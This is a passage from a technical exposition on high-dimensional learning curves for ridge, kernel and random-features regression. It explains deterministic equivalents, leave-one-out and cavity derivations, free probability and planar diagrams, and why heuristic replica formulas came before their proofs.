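Other convex losses, such as the logistic loss, still have a single valley, but the integral is no longer an explicit Gaussian one. *Universal mean field upper bound for the generalisation gap* (2022) argues that convexity guarantees that the replica-symmetric ansatz gives the exact solution of the saddle-point equations. Loureiro lists convex problems as one of two classes in which replica symmetry is provable, the other being inference by a statistician who knows the true distribution of the signal and the noise. Neither statement justifies the continuation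 or the swap of limits, so a convex loss makes a replica formula far more credible but doesn't prove it. Convexity also doesn't remove the need for Gaussian inputs, which the calculation above used to make the numbers x·u_a − ε jointly Gaussian.

For non-convex problems, the replica formulas are still mostly conjectures. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, note that existing theory gives sharp asymptotic results for convex losses under simple data distributions. For training problems with many separated minima, which include small neural networks, they use the replica method only to state conjectures, and they prove what their algorithm achieves by other means.

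For ridge regression, we can also do without the copies. κ is the trace of a resolvent, and its equation follows from how the resolvent changes when we add one more training example.

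## What is a deterministic equivalent, and where does its usual derivation stop short of a proof?

The resolvent G = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ depends on the random data, yet the replica calculation ended in a formula with nothing random in it. Random-matrix theory accounts for this by comparing G with a fixed matrix. In the definition that Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, use, a non-random matrix B is a *deterministic equivalent* of a random matrix A if

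$$\mathrm{Tr}\,\Theta(A - B) \to 0$$

as the sizes grow, for every non-random *test matrix* Θ in a suitable class. Taking Θ = I/d compares the average eigenvalues of A and B. Taking Θ = uuᵀ for a fixed vector u compares the numbers uᵀAu and uᵀBu, and Θ = vuᵀ does the same for the bilinear form uᵀAv.

The example throughout this section has n = 200, d = 100, isotropic inputs, λ = 20, a target w₀ of length 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.25. We work with λG, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. Its deterministic equivalent is 0.148 times the identity matrix, even though its eigenvalues spread from about 0.03 to 0.54 by the Marchenko–Pastur law. If we fix a unit vector u before drawing the data, uᵀ(λG)u will be close to 0.148, because u is a mixture of many eigenvectors. If we instead choose u to be the top eigenvector after seeing the data, we get about 0.54. So the equivalence holds only for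 directions that don't depend on the data, such as w₀.

### Leaving one sample out

Let the inputs now have any covariance matrix Σ, with x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the coordinates of z are independent with mean zero and variance one. The penalty λ grows in proportion to n. By the definition of G,

$$\lambda G + \sum_{i=1}^n G x_i x_i^\top = I .$$

The difficulty is that G and x_i depend on each other. Let G₋ᵢ be the resolvent computed without example i, which is independent of x_i. The *Sherman–Morrison identity* describes how an inverse changes when we add a matrix of the form xxᵀ:

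$$(M + xx^\top)^{-1} = M^{-1} - \frac{M^{-1}xx^\top M^{-1}}{1 + x^\top M^{-1}x}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Gx_i = \frac{G_{-i}x_i}{1 + x_i^\top G_{-i}x_i}.$$

Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\lambda G + \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{G_{-i}x_i x_i^\top}{1 + x_i^\top G_{-i}x_i} = I .$$

Everything so far is exact, and the first approximation is in the denominator. Since x_i is independent of G₋ᵢ, the quadratic form x_iᵀG₋ᵢx_i has mean Tr ΣG₋ᵢ, and we replace it by that mean. In the example, with Gaussian inputs, the mean is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the replacement is rough for a single sample. The standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n and would be 0.013 at a hundred times the size.

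We next replace Tr ΣG₋ᵢ by κ = Tr ΣG. This step is safe, because removing one example changes the trace by at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by λ. We also treat κ as non-random. Finally, we replace G₋ᵢx_ix_iᵀ by GΣ, its approximate average, in a sum of n terms. The result is

$$\lambda G + \frac{n}{1+\kappa}\,G\Sigma \approx I, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G \approx \Big(\lambda I + \frac{n}{1+\kappa}\Sigma\Big)^{-1}.$$

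With ν = λ(1 + κ)/n, as in the replica calculation, this becomes

$$\lambda G \approx \nu(\Sigma + \nu I)^{-1} .$$

We still don't know κ. But κ is itself the trace of ΣG, so we can multiply the approximation by Σ and take the trace. That gives κ = (ν/λ) Tr Σ(Σ + νI)⁻¹, and since κ = nν/λ − 1,

$$n - \frac{\lambda}{\nu} = \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma(\Sigma + \nu I)^{-1}.$$

This is the fixed-point equation for a general covariance. For Σ = I it reduces to the equation from the replica method. It has exactly one positive solution because the left side rises and the right side falls as ν grows, as Defilippis and colleagues show in one line.

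The right side is roughly the number of directions the data can resolve at penalty level ν. A direction in which Σ has eigenvalue s contributes s/(s + ν), which is near 1 when s is much larger than ν and near 0 when s is much smaller.

### From one resolvent to the test error

With correlated inputs, an error of w − w₀ in the weights costs (w − w₀)ᵀΣ(w − w₀) in excess risk. The two parts of the risk are therefore

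$$\text{squared bias} = \lambda^2\, w_0^\top G\Sigma G w_0, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,(\Sigma G X^\top X G),$$

and both contain two resolvents. The variance is the easier one, because GXᵀXG = G − λG², which is the derivative of λG with respect to λ. So we can differentiate the deterministic equivalent. *Mitigating multiple descents* treats this as a general rule: its 2022 proof obtains the variance matrix by differentiating the equivalent of a single resolvent. Write

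$$D = \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^2(\Sigma+\nu I)^{-2}.$$

Differentiating ν(Σ + νI)⁻¹ with respect to ν, multiplying by Σ and taking the trace gives D. Differentiating the fixed-point equation, in the form λ = nν − ν Tr Σ(Σ + νI)⁻¹, gives dλ/dν = n − D. The variance is therefore σ²D/(n − D).

The deterministic equivalent of a product of random matrices need not be the product of their equivalents. For the bias, replacing each G in λ²GΣG with its equivalent gives ν²(Σ + νI)⁻¹Σ(Σ + νI)⁻¹, which is wrong because the two copies of G come from the same data and their fluctuations are correlated.

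Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, avoid the problem with another derivative. Add a small multiple JΣ to the matrix before inverting it, and call the result G_J = (XᵀX + λI + JΣ)⁻¹. Its derivative with respect to J, at J = 0, is −GΣG. Leaving one sample out works for G_J as before and gives

$$G_J \approx (\lambda I + a\Sigma)^{-1}, \qquad a = J + \frac{n}{1+\kappa_J}, \qquad \kappa_J = \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma G_J .$$

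Raising J by a small amount raises a directly. It also shrinks κ_J, which raises a further. Solving for the total effect gives da/dJ = 1/(1 − D/n), and so

$$\text{squared bias} \approx \frac{\nu^2\, w_0^\top\Sigma(\Sigma+\nu I)^{-2}w_0}{1 - D/n}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \sigma^2\frac{D/n}{1 - D/n}.$$

The naive formula lacks the denominator of the bias. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) writes the deterministic equivalent of two resolvents with any matrix between them as the naive product plus a correction. It interprets the naive term as a bias, the error of the predictor averaged over all possible training sets, and the correction as a variance, which measures how much a noise-free fit varies from one training set to the next.

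Eigenvalues alone can't determine a learning curve, because the bias formula also depends on the direction of w₀. Suppose, with n, d and λ as in the example, that half the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.9 and half are 0.1. The fixed-point equation then gives ν = 0.150. The squared bias is 0.7 per cent of the variance of the signal x·w₀ if w₀ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.9, and 48 per cent if its eigenvalue is 0.1. The spectrum is the same in both cases, so a theorem about spectra isn't enough to calculate the bias, which requires the quadratic form in the direction w₀.

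### The example in numbers

For Σ = I, the equation to solve is 200 − 20/ν = 100/(1 + ν), and its positive root is ν ≈ 0.174. Both sides then equal about 85.2, so the penalised fit has about 85 effective parameters out of 100. Also, D = 100/(1.174)² ≈ 72.5, so D/n ≈ 0.363.

The numerator of the bias is ν²/(1 + ν)² ≈ 0.022, and dividing by 0.637 gives a squared bias of 0.035. The variance is 0.25 × 72.5/127.5 ≈ 0.142. They add up to an excess risk of 0.177, compared with 0.25 without a penalty. The best penalty, λ = σ²d/r² = 25, would give 0.175. The naive bias formula would give an excess risk of 0.164.

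We can check such a prediction without knowing w₀. Applying the Sherman–Morrison identity to the fitted weights gives another exact relation:

$$y_i - x_i\cdot\hat w = \frac{y_i - x_i\cdot\hat w_{-i}}{1 + x_i^\top G_{-i}x_i} .$$

The numerator on the right is the error on example i of a model trained without that example. Each training residual is thus a test residual divided by about 1 + κ. In the example 1 + κ = 1.742, so a test error of 0.427 (the excess risk plus the noise) corresponds to a mean squared training error of 0.141. *Generalised cross-validation*, an old statistical method, reverses this shrinkage by multiplying the training error by an estimate of (1 + κ)² computed from X alone. Stark and Dörnemann prove that its error is of order 1/√n, uniformly over penalties λ/n in any fixed interval of positive numbers, if the inputs and the noise have bounded fourth moments.

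### The cavity method

Physicists arrived at the same idea from spin glasses. In 1987 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Miguel Virasoro introduced the *cavity method*, in which you remove one spin from a large magnet, work out how the rest behave around the hole, and put the spin back. This recovers the replica results without a continuation in the number of copies. In regression we can remove an example or a coordinate of the input, and doing both gives the learning curve without any derivative trick.

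Take Σ = I. We have just seen what removing an example does: the mean squared training residual is (q + σ²)/(1 + κ)², where q is the excess risk. Now remove coordinate a from the model. Let c be the column of X that holds this coordinate, let u be the responses without its contribution, and let M be the n×n matrix that turns responses into training residuals for the reduced model. Minimising over all the other weights leaves a problem in a single unknown, with the exact solution

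$$\hat w_a = \frac{c^\top M c\; w_{0,a} + c^\top M u}{c^\top M c + \lambda} .$$

The column c is independent of M and u. So cᵀMc is close to Tr M, which is n/(1 + κ) = λ/ν. The term cᵀMu is a sum of many independent contributions with mean zero, and its variance is the squared length of the residual vector Mu, or n(q + σ²)/(1 + κ)². Substituting both, squaring the error in ŵ_a and adding over the d coordinates gives

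$$q = \frac{\nu^2 r^2 + \gamma\,(q + \sigma^2)}{(1+\nu)^2} .$$

Solving for q recovers the replica formula exactly. The r² term in the equation comes from shrinking each weight towards zero. Each weight also picks up noise, and the errors in all the other weights act on it like extra noise of variance q on top of σ².

The cavity argument makes the same approximations as the leave-one-out derivation. It replaces quadratic forms by traces and assumes that averages such as κ barely vary between data sets, a property physicists call self-averaging. For losses other than squared error there is no exact Sherman–Morrison identity, so one also has to approximate, to first order, how the rest of the system responds when the removed piece is put back.

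### Free probability

Two other derivations don't track individual samples. One uses *free probability*, founded by Dan Voiculescu, which studies random variables that don't commute, such as large matrices. It replaces independence with *freeness*. Two large matrices A and B are asymptotically free if the normalised trace (the trace divided by d) of any alternating product p₁(A)q₁(B)p₂(A)q₂(B)… tends to zero whenever the normalised trace of each polynomial factor tends to zero. For example, if A and B are free and have trace zero, the normalised trace of ABAB tends to zero. For independent random numbers a and b with mean zero, however, the mean of abab equals the mean of a²b², which is positive. Freeness holds when the eigenvectors of one matrix point in generic directions relative to those of the other.

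We can write the sample covariance matrix as XᵀX/n = Σ^(1/2)WΣ^(1/2), where W is the sample covariance of the uncorrelated vectors z. Voiculescu's *S-transform* is a function S_A that one computes from the eigenvalues of A. If t(z) is the normalised trace of A(zI − A)⁻¹, then S_A satisfies t = 1/(zS_A(t) − 1). For free matrices, the S-transform of the product is the product of the S-transforms. For W it is 1/(1 + γt). Atanasov and colleagues show that multiplying Σ by the noise matrix W has the same effect, in the resolvent, as rescaling the penalty by the S-transform of W:

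$$\nu = \frac{\lambda}{n}\,S_W = \frac{\lambda/n}{1 - \frac1n \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma(\Sigma+\nu I)^{-1}} .$$

Clearing the fraction gives the fixed-point equation. In the example S_W = 1.742, the same number as 1 + κ.

The derivation takes a few lines and assumes that W is free of Σ. This is a theorem for Gaussian inputs, because the eigenvectors of W form a uniformly random rotation, but it can be false for other data. For example, if each input has a single nonzero coordinate, as in a one-hot encoding of words, then XᵀX, W and Σ are all diagonal and commute, so W and Σ are far from free.

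### Planar diagrams

The diagrammatic route expands the resolvent in powers of XᵀX and averages term by term. For Gaussian entries, the average of a product is a sum over all ways of pairing up the factors. The second power shows how this works. With Σ = I,

$$\Big\langle \tfrac1d\mathrm{Tr}\,\big(\tfrac1n X^\top X\big)^2\Big\rangle = \frac{1}{dn^2}\sum_{i,j,a,b}\langle X_{ia}X_{ib}X_{jb}X_{ja}\rangle = 1 + \gamma + \frac1n .$$

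There are three pairings of the four factors. Two of them pair each factor with a neighbour, and they contribute 1 and γ. The third pairs the first factor with the third and the second with the fourth. If we draw the pairs as arcs above the line, these arcs cross, and this pairing contributes only 1/n. For n = 200 and d = 100, the three terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.005.

The method keeps only diagrams without crossings, which are called *planar*. These can be summed to all orders because any planar diagram breaks up into smaller planar diagrams. Atanasov and colleagues derive the S-transform rule using a version of this method that averages over random rotations.

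Dropping the crossing diagrams is harmless for any fixed power, since there are finitely many and each is of order 1/n or smaller. But their number grows very fast with the power. At the twentieth power there are about 3 × 10²³ pairings, of which about 7 billion are planar, so comparing sizes directly doesn't show that the discarded terms stay small when summed to infinite order. The expansion in XᵀX/λ also doesn't converge unless λ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. In the example, that eigenvalue is about 583 and λ is 20.

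For the eigenvalues of isotropic Gaussian data, the gap is easy to close. Each moment of the spectrum converges to the corresponding moment of the Marchenko–Pastur law. That law is supported on a bounded interval, so its moments determine it, unlike those of the log-normal variable on which the replica method failed. Convergence of the spectrum then gives the trace of the resolvent at any λ proportional to n. The formal sum gives the correct answer, but the proof doesn't use it.

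### What a proof must add

None of these rules is doubtful in itself. Marchenko and Pastur proved a theorem in 1967. According to *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (Schröder, Cui and colleagues, 2023), mathematicians recognised only much later that the relation between Σ and the sample covariance extends from eigenvalues to eigenvectors, first for Gaussian inputs and inputs of the form Σ^(1/2)z, and more recently for general inputs that satisfy a concentration assumption. Using the rules remains heuristic for data or models where nobody has checked the hypotheses.

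**Quadratic forms must concentrate for the actual data.** If the coordinates of z are independent with bounded fourth moments, the variance of zᵀAz is at most a constant times the sum of the squared entries of A, which is enough for concentration. Without independent coordinates, concentration can fail even when the covariance is the identity. Louart (2021), in *Resolvent Convergence under Heterogeneous Second-Moment Profiles and Quadratic-Form Control*, gives such an example, in which each input has a uniformly random direction and a squared length of d/5 or 9d/5 with equal probability. The quadratic form x_iᵀG₋ᵢx_i is then close to κ/5 for short inputs and 9κ/5 for long ones, rather than κ.

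We can redo the leave-one-out calculation for such inputs by keeping the two groups separate. With the same n, d, λ, w₀ and σ² as before, κ rises from 0.742 to 0.983 and the excess risk from 0.177 to 0.229. Applying the standard formula to these inputs because their covariance is the identity would therefore underestimate the excess risk by more than a fifth, and increasing n and d would not help.

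Louart handles this case by giving each input its own second-moment matrix. His error bounds depend explicitly on how much the quadratic forms fluctuate, so they don't require independent coordinates, and they show how much concentration is enough. *Quantitative deterministic equivalent of sample covariance matrices with a general dependence structure* (2022) also allows the coordinates within an input to depend on each other, and its proof again uses the leave-one-out resolvent. With their stronger concentration assumption, Defilippis and colleagues get bounds that don't depend on the feature dimension.

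**The errors must average out.** Replacing G₋ᵢx_ix_iᵀ by GΣ in the sum leaves n error terms. Each has mean zero given the other samples, but that doesn't guarantee that their average is small. A 2011 paper by Francisco Rubio and Xavier Mestre includes a lemma claiming that the average is small for any matrices C₋ᵢ that depend only on the other samples and are suitably bounded. Stark and Dörnemann show that the lemma is false. Let each input consist of two independent random signs, ε_i and η_i, and let C₋ᵢ have zeros on its diagonal and half the product of all the other samples' signs in each off-diagonal entry. Then x_iᵀC₋ᵢx_i is the product of every sign in the data set. All n terms are therefore the same number, +1 or −1, and their average is that number too.

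The original proof treated each term as if it depended only on earlier samples, but C₋ᵢ also depends on later ones. Other authors used or adapted the lemma for fifteen years, including in a proof that cross-validation is consistent for ridge regression. Stark and Dörnemann note that the conclusions of those papers need not be false. Their repair uses the special structure of the resolvent. By Sherman–Morrison, removing a second sample j barely changes G₋ᵢ, so the error terms for i and j are nearly uncorrelated.

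**The fixed point must be stable.** The actual trace κ̂ = Tr ΣG satisfies the self-consistent equation only up to a small error, so to conclude that κ̂ is close to κ, we need to show that an approximate solution lies near the exact one. Write the equation as κ = F(κ). The slope of F at the solution is D/n, so an error of size δ in the equation becomes an error of about δ/(1 − D/n) in κ. For positive λ, the fixed-point equation implies that D is less than n, so the factor 1/(1 − D/n) is finite. It is 1.6 in the example and about 50 at n = d with λ/n = 0.0001.

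This denominator also appears in the bias and the variance, so near the interpolation threshold the predicted risk is both large and more sensitive to every approximation made in deriving it.

**Products of two resolvents need their own bound.** An accurate formula can have an inaccurate derivative. For example, an error of sin(kλ)/k tends to zero as k grows, but its derivative, cos(kλ), doesn't. The usual remedy is to let λ take complex values. Cauchy's integral formula bounds the derivative of an analytic function at a point by the function's size on a circle around that point, and the resolvent is analytic away from the matrix's spectrum. Stark and Dörnemann prove two-resolvent bounds without a J derivative. They show that one can replace the Σ between the resolvents with XᵀX/n, up to a known factor, and the product then splits into single resolvents. A new combination of matrices can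 require a new proof, such as the leave-one-out proof in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026).

For the ridge risk, Stark and Dörnemann's error bound is of order ‖w₀‖²/√n + σ²/n. The variance has the better rate because it is a trace, which averages over all d directions, while the bias depends on the single direction w₀. Their theorem needs only bounded fourth moments and allows d/n to approach 1, whereas the corresponding theorem of Hastie and colleagues assumes bounded moments of every order and requires d/n to stay bounded away from 1.

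**The bounds must hold as λ shrinks.** Stark and Dörnemann can let d/n approach 1 because they keep λ/n above a fixed positive number. Their constants depend on that number, and Louart also does not claim uniformity near zero. Other papers give the dependence explicitly. The bound of Schröder and colleagues grows like the ninth power of the reciprocal of the distance to the half-line containing the spectrum, so halving a small penalty multiplies the bound by 512. Such bounds probably far overstate the true error, but the ridgeless limit still needs its own argument. For kernels with infinitely many features, Atanasov and colleagues say it is unclear whether one can exchange the ridgeless limit with the limit of large feature dimension.

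A result derived from these formulas can therefore still be a conjecture even if the algebra is correct. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) prove that one large random-features model does at least as well as an average of several smaller ones with the same total number of features, when each option uses its best penalty. Their proof starts from deterministic equivalents derived by assuming that Gaussian projections can replace the nonlinear features. They state this assumption and say that Defilippis and colleagues have justified it rigorously for a single model. For an average of several models, their result is a theorem conditional on this assumption.

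## Why did many formulas arrive before their proofs?

Marchenko and Pastur's 1967 theorem already contained most of what is needed to derive learning curves for ridge regression. Physicists derived the same curves in a different way in the late 1980s. Elizabeth Gardner had used the replica method to calculate how many patterns one artificial neuron can store, and others then applied it to learning, usually checking their formulas by simulation.

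### Perceptrons, 1989 to 1994

A *perceptron* is a single artificial neuron that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If it outputs that sum directly, training it is linear regression. In *Phase transitions in simple learning* (1989), Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson analyzed this training using statistical dynamics and found a transition where the number of training patterns equals the number of inputs.

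Krogh and Hertz's *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* then derived the test error of a perceptron that learns from a "teacher" perceptron by gradient descent. Without noise, the final error is 1 − n/d for n below d and zero above. This is the squared bias in the ridgeless formula that Hastie and colleagues proved in 2019. Krogh and Hertz also added random perturbations of strength T to the weights during training. For n above d, the extra error is T times an average of reciprocal eigenvalues, which equals Tγ/(1 − γ). This is the ridgeless variance with T in place of σ², so their result also included the peak at n = d.

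The physicists cited the 1989 paper for the eigenvalue density, which it had derived from a diagrammatic expansion. That density is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which had been a theorem for 22 years by then, and Breiman and Freedman's exact risk formula was six years old. In this case, the main ingredients had already been proved, and the physicists worked without those proofs.

In 1994 Peter Sollich, in *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant*, replaced the diagrams with a shorter argument. He added training examples one at a time and used the Sherman–Morrison identity to show that each step introduces a random error of order d^(−3/2). Over n steps these errors add up to at most order 1/√d, which gives most of a proof that the resolvent trace settles to a fixed value. The same argument gave him the fixed-point equation for correlated inputs. He also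 calculated the first finite-size correction and found that the limiting formula is accurate for d well above 5, at any penalty and noise level, provided n/d is below 0.8 or above 1.72.

No such theorem covered nonlinear perceptrons, because their solutions are not resolvents. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) applied the replica method to a perceptron that learns a rule from noisy examples. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found that when the weights can take only discrete values, the error can drop suddenly to zero as the number of examples grows.

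*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), a longer study by the same three physicists, compared the replica method with the *annealed approximation*, which replaces the average of log Z with the logarithm of the average of Z. The latter is much easier to calculate, but rare data sets can dominate the average of Z, as in the coin-flip example. The approximation was very good when some setting of the weights reproduced the target rule exactly, but otherwise it generally got the shape of the learning curve wrong.

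### Gaussian processes, 1998 to 2001

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariances K(x, x′). If the target comes from this distribution, the best prediction is kernel regression with kernel K and penalty λ = σ².

Decompose the kernel as

$$K(x,x') = \sum_k s_k\,\phi_k(x)\,\phi_k(x'),$$

where the functions φ_k have mean square one and are uncorrelated over the inputs. The kernel's features are then √s_k φ_k(x), and their variances are the *kernel eigenvalues* s_k.

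Sollich, in *Learning curves for Gaussian processes* (1998), again added one example at a time. The update is a ratio of two random quantities, and he averaged the numerator and the denominator separately. He also treated n as a continuous variable. The resulting formula for the average excess risk E is

$$E = \sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{s_k} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2 + E}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Setting ν = (σ² + E)/n turns it into the fixed-point equation of the previous section.

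Sollich tested the formula on inputs spread uniformly over an interval or a square, with rough and smooth covariance functions. On the interval with noise variance 0.1, its predictions were indistinguishable from the simulated curve. The rigorous upper and lower bounds available in 1998, due to Manfred Opper, were one to two orders of magnitude apart, so the heuristic formula was more useful for numerical estimates.

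A cruder variant of the formula gave larger values, and every simulated curve lay between the two. Sollich conjectured that they were true upper and lower bounds, at least for covariance functions that depend only on x − x′. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that he and Anason Halees later found counterexamples.

Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression* (2001), also showed that any formula based only on the eigenvalues has limited accuracy, because problems with the same eigenvalues can have different errors. Suppose the target is a random linear function of 100 independent Gaussian inputs, with 100 kernel eigenvalues of 1/100. At 100 examples and σ² = 0.01, the formula gives E = 0.095, which is about right. Now suppose the input falls into one of 100 equally likely bins, each with an independent random target value of variance one. The eigenvalues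 are the same, so the formula still gives 0.095, but about 37 of the bins will contain no example, and the actual error is about 0.37.

### Kernel regression, 2020

Interest revived when theorists worked out which kernel describes the training of very wide neural networks, the *neural tangent kernel*. Two groups then published learning curves for an arbitrary target function, four months apart. With a_k for the coefficient of φ_k in the target, both amount to the previous section's risk formula, with the kernel eigenvalues in place of the covariance eigenvalues:

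$$\text{test error} = \frac{\sum_k a_k^2\,\nu^2/(s_k+\nu)^2 + \sigma^2}{1 - D/n}.$$

Here ν solves the same fixed-point equation as before, and D is again the sum of s_k²/(s_k + ν)².

*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (February 2020) treats the case σ = 0. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived the result in two heuristic ways, first with Sollich's approximations (separate averages and a continuous n), and then with replicas, a symmetry ansatz and a saddle point at finite size.

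In June, Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, proved the formula by assuming that the predictor's mean and variance behave as if the features were jointly Gaussian. Features of ordinary data are not jointly Gaussian. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, cos x and cos 2x are uncorrelated and would be independent if they were jointly Gaussian, but cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, so the first determines the second. The theorem is therefore conditional on the assumption. It bounds the error as a fraction of the predicted risk, and this bound is small only if λ is much larger than √n times the sum of the eigenvalues. The bound is uninformative in the ridgeless limit, which corresponds to a fully trained wide network.

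The two papers agree on the total error but not on how it divides among the φ_k. Take the example from the previous section (n = 200, d = 100, λ = 20), without noise and with w₀ along the first coordinate. Bordelon and colleagues' formula puts the whole error of 0.035 in the first coordinate. Jacot and colleagues' formula puts 0.022 there and spreads 0.012 over the other 99. The second division is correct because a fit to finite data always wrongly assigns some of the missing signal to other features. Bordelon and colleagues had warned that this property of their formula was an artefact of the approximation. Their replica calculation produced the same artefact, so the agreement between their two derivations did not rule it out.

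Their experiments covered a lot of ground:

- They ran regression with the neural tangent kernel on synthetic data and compared the error at each frequency of the target.
- They trained actual networks, including one with two layers and 10,000 hidden units and one with four layers and 500 units per hidden layer.
- They used a Gaussian kernel in 20 dimensions with several penalties.
- They took 8,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and treated them as the entire population, which let them compute the eigenvalues and the a_k exactly.

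The theory fitted closely throughout, including in ridgeless cases that no theorem covered.

Jacot and colleagues asked whether one can predict the test error from the training data alone. Their estimator is algebraically the same as generalised cross-validation. It closely matched the measured test error on 2,000 MNIST sevens and nines and on 1,000 samples from a particle-physics dataset, for three kernels and many penalties. With only 200 images it still found the best settings, as did ordinary cross-validation.

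The Gaussian assumption fails in some settings. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) tested the same estimator on low-dimensional data. The assumption worked at large penalties but failed at small ones, and the penalty at which this crossover occurs shrinks as a power of the sample size.

### Random features, where the theorem kept pace

For random-features regression in the proportional limit, the proof came first. Mei and Montanari proved the formula in 2019. In 2020, Gerace and co-workers published a replica derivation that also covers classification and other convex losses.

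Later work studied *polynomial scaling*, in which n and p grow like powers of d. In the proportional limit, a model can learn little more than the linear part of the target, because a general quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients and learning it takes about that many examples.

Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore posted a replica calculation for this regime in February 2024, in *Random features and polynomial rules*. They also simulated a classification task with a quadratic target, d = 30 and p = 10,000. The error drops in one step when n is around 30, drops again around 450, and then peaks near n = p. The theory follows the simulation throughout.

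In March 2024, Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz proved sharp asymptotics for random feature ridge regression in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*. Their result lets the number of samples n and the number of features p grow as any positive powers of the input dimension d. If n is much smaller than p, the model does as well as kernel regression. If p is much smaller than n, the error is the best that p features can achieve. The double-descent peak occurs at n = p.

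The two results overlap only partly. Hu and colleagues need inputs uniform on a sphere and squared loss, while Aguirre-López and colleagues need Gaussian inputs but allow any convex loss. Aguirre-López and colleagues acknowledge that, before their replica paper, mathematicians had already established the staircase away from its steps. The exact shape at each step and at the peak was still unknown.

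| Learning curve | Heuristic derivation | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, isotropic inputs | 1989 | Eigenvalues 1967; risk without a penalty, Gaussian inputs and n above d, 1983; with a penalty, 2013–2016 |
| Kernel regression | 1998 for targets from the kernel's own Gaussian process; February 2020 for any target | June 2020, if the features act as Gaussian |
| Random features, proportional limit | 2020 | 2019 |
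| Random features, any kernel eigenvalues | 2023 | 2024, if the features concentrate |
| Random features, polynomial scaling | February 2024 | March 2024 |

### What explains the order

Replica calculations are easy to extend to new loss functions. In the calculation for ridge regression, the loss enters only through the average over a single example, and the covariance of the inputs enters elsewhere, so a new loss means redoing one term. A proof built on the Sherman–Morrison identity works only for the square loss. In both random-features cases, the theorem covered ridge regression and the replica paper covered convex losses in general, which fits this explanation. But the ability to handle more losses can't explain why ridge regression itself had heuristic derivations, since random-matrix theory could handle it too.

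Another common explanation is that the formula had to come first because many proofs start from a candidate answer and show that the random quantity is close to it. This explanation is weak for squared loss but more plausible for losses where the fitted weights have no explicit formula. For squared loss, Jacot and colleagues define ν as the solution of the fixed-point equation and then prove that a trace computed from the data is close to 1/ν. But their equation came from random-matrix theory, and it can be derived without any guess by leaving one sample out.

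For kernels, the main obstacle was that the features φ_k(x) are all functions of the same input, while most theorems of the time required independent coordinates. That requirement could not simply be dropped, because the formula is false for some dependent features, as the example with 100 bins shows. A conditional theorem came 22 years after Sollich's formula. Mathematicians had the same difficulty. Jacot and colleagues note that a 2017 paper on random-matrix methods for neural networks could state its formula for the risk only as a conjecture, because the variance was hard to control.

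The two communities also had different goals. Learning theorists in the early 1990s worked with bounds that hold for every input distribution, up to constants, while physicists wanted the typical curve for one distribution and trusted a simulation to confirm it. Sollich complained in 1994 that many non-physicists suspected statistical physics was valid only for systems of around 10²³ parts. Thirty years later, Aguirre-López and colleagues still said the formal hypotheses behind their Gaussian step were beyond their paper's scope and checked the step numerically.

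*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, a 1990s paper by two of the physicists and two learning theorists, is the best evidence that standards mattered, and not only ability. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues avoided replicas "because of our desire for rigor", since nobody had justified the interchange of limits. A hypothesis with error ε agrees with n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The standard bound treats every hypothesis whose error is above some threshold as if its error equaled the threshold. Haussler and colleagues instead counted the hypotheses at each error level and added up their probabilities of agreeing with all the examples. This was enough to prove that some learning curves drop suddenly, as the physicists had predicted, but it gave upper bounds instead of exact curves, mostly for finite sets of hypotheses.

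That divide has since narrowed. Bruno Loureiro, whose 2024 lectures teach the replica method, also proved that year's theorem on random features with Defilippis and Misiakiewicz. Misiakiewicz is also one of the three who proved the polynomial-scaling result.

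## Why must invertibility and conditioning be proved separately?

A positive penalty λ keeps the eigenvalues of the resolvent at or below 1/λ for any data, but this bound becomes infinite in the ridgeless limit. Replacing it requires a theorem about the smallest singular value of a random matrix, and some published formulas are derived by assuming such a result without proof.

### How much damage one eigenvalue can do

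For isotropic inputs, the variance part of the excess risk is a sum over the eigenvalues t of XᵀX:

$$\sigma^2\sum_t \frac{t}{(t+\lambda)^2}.$$

Each term is at most σ²/(4λ), which it reaches at t = λ. In the running example (n = 200, d = 100, λ = 20, σ² = 0.25), this maximum is 0.003, while the total variance is 0.142. A single misplaced eigenvalue therefore has little effect on the variance, and the effect shrinks as n and λ grow together.

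At λ = 0 the terms become σ²/t, which grows without bound as t approaches 0. The smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n should be near 0.086, and would then add about 0.015 to an excess risk of 0.25. If it were one millionth, it would add 1,250, although the whole signal has size 1, and the eigenvalue histogram would look almost the same. An eigenvalue of XᵀX/n equal to 1/n adds exactly σ² to the ridgeless risk at every n.

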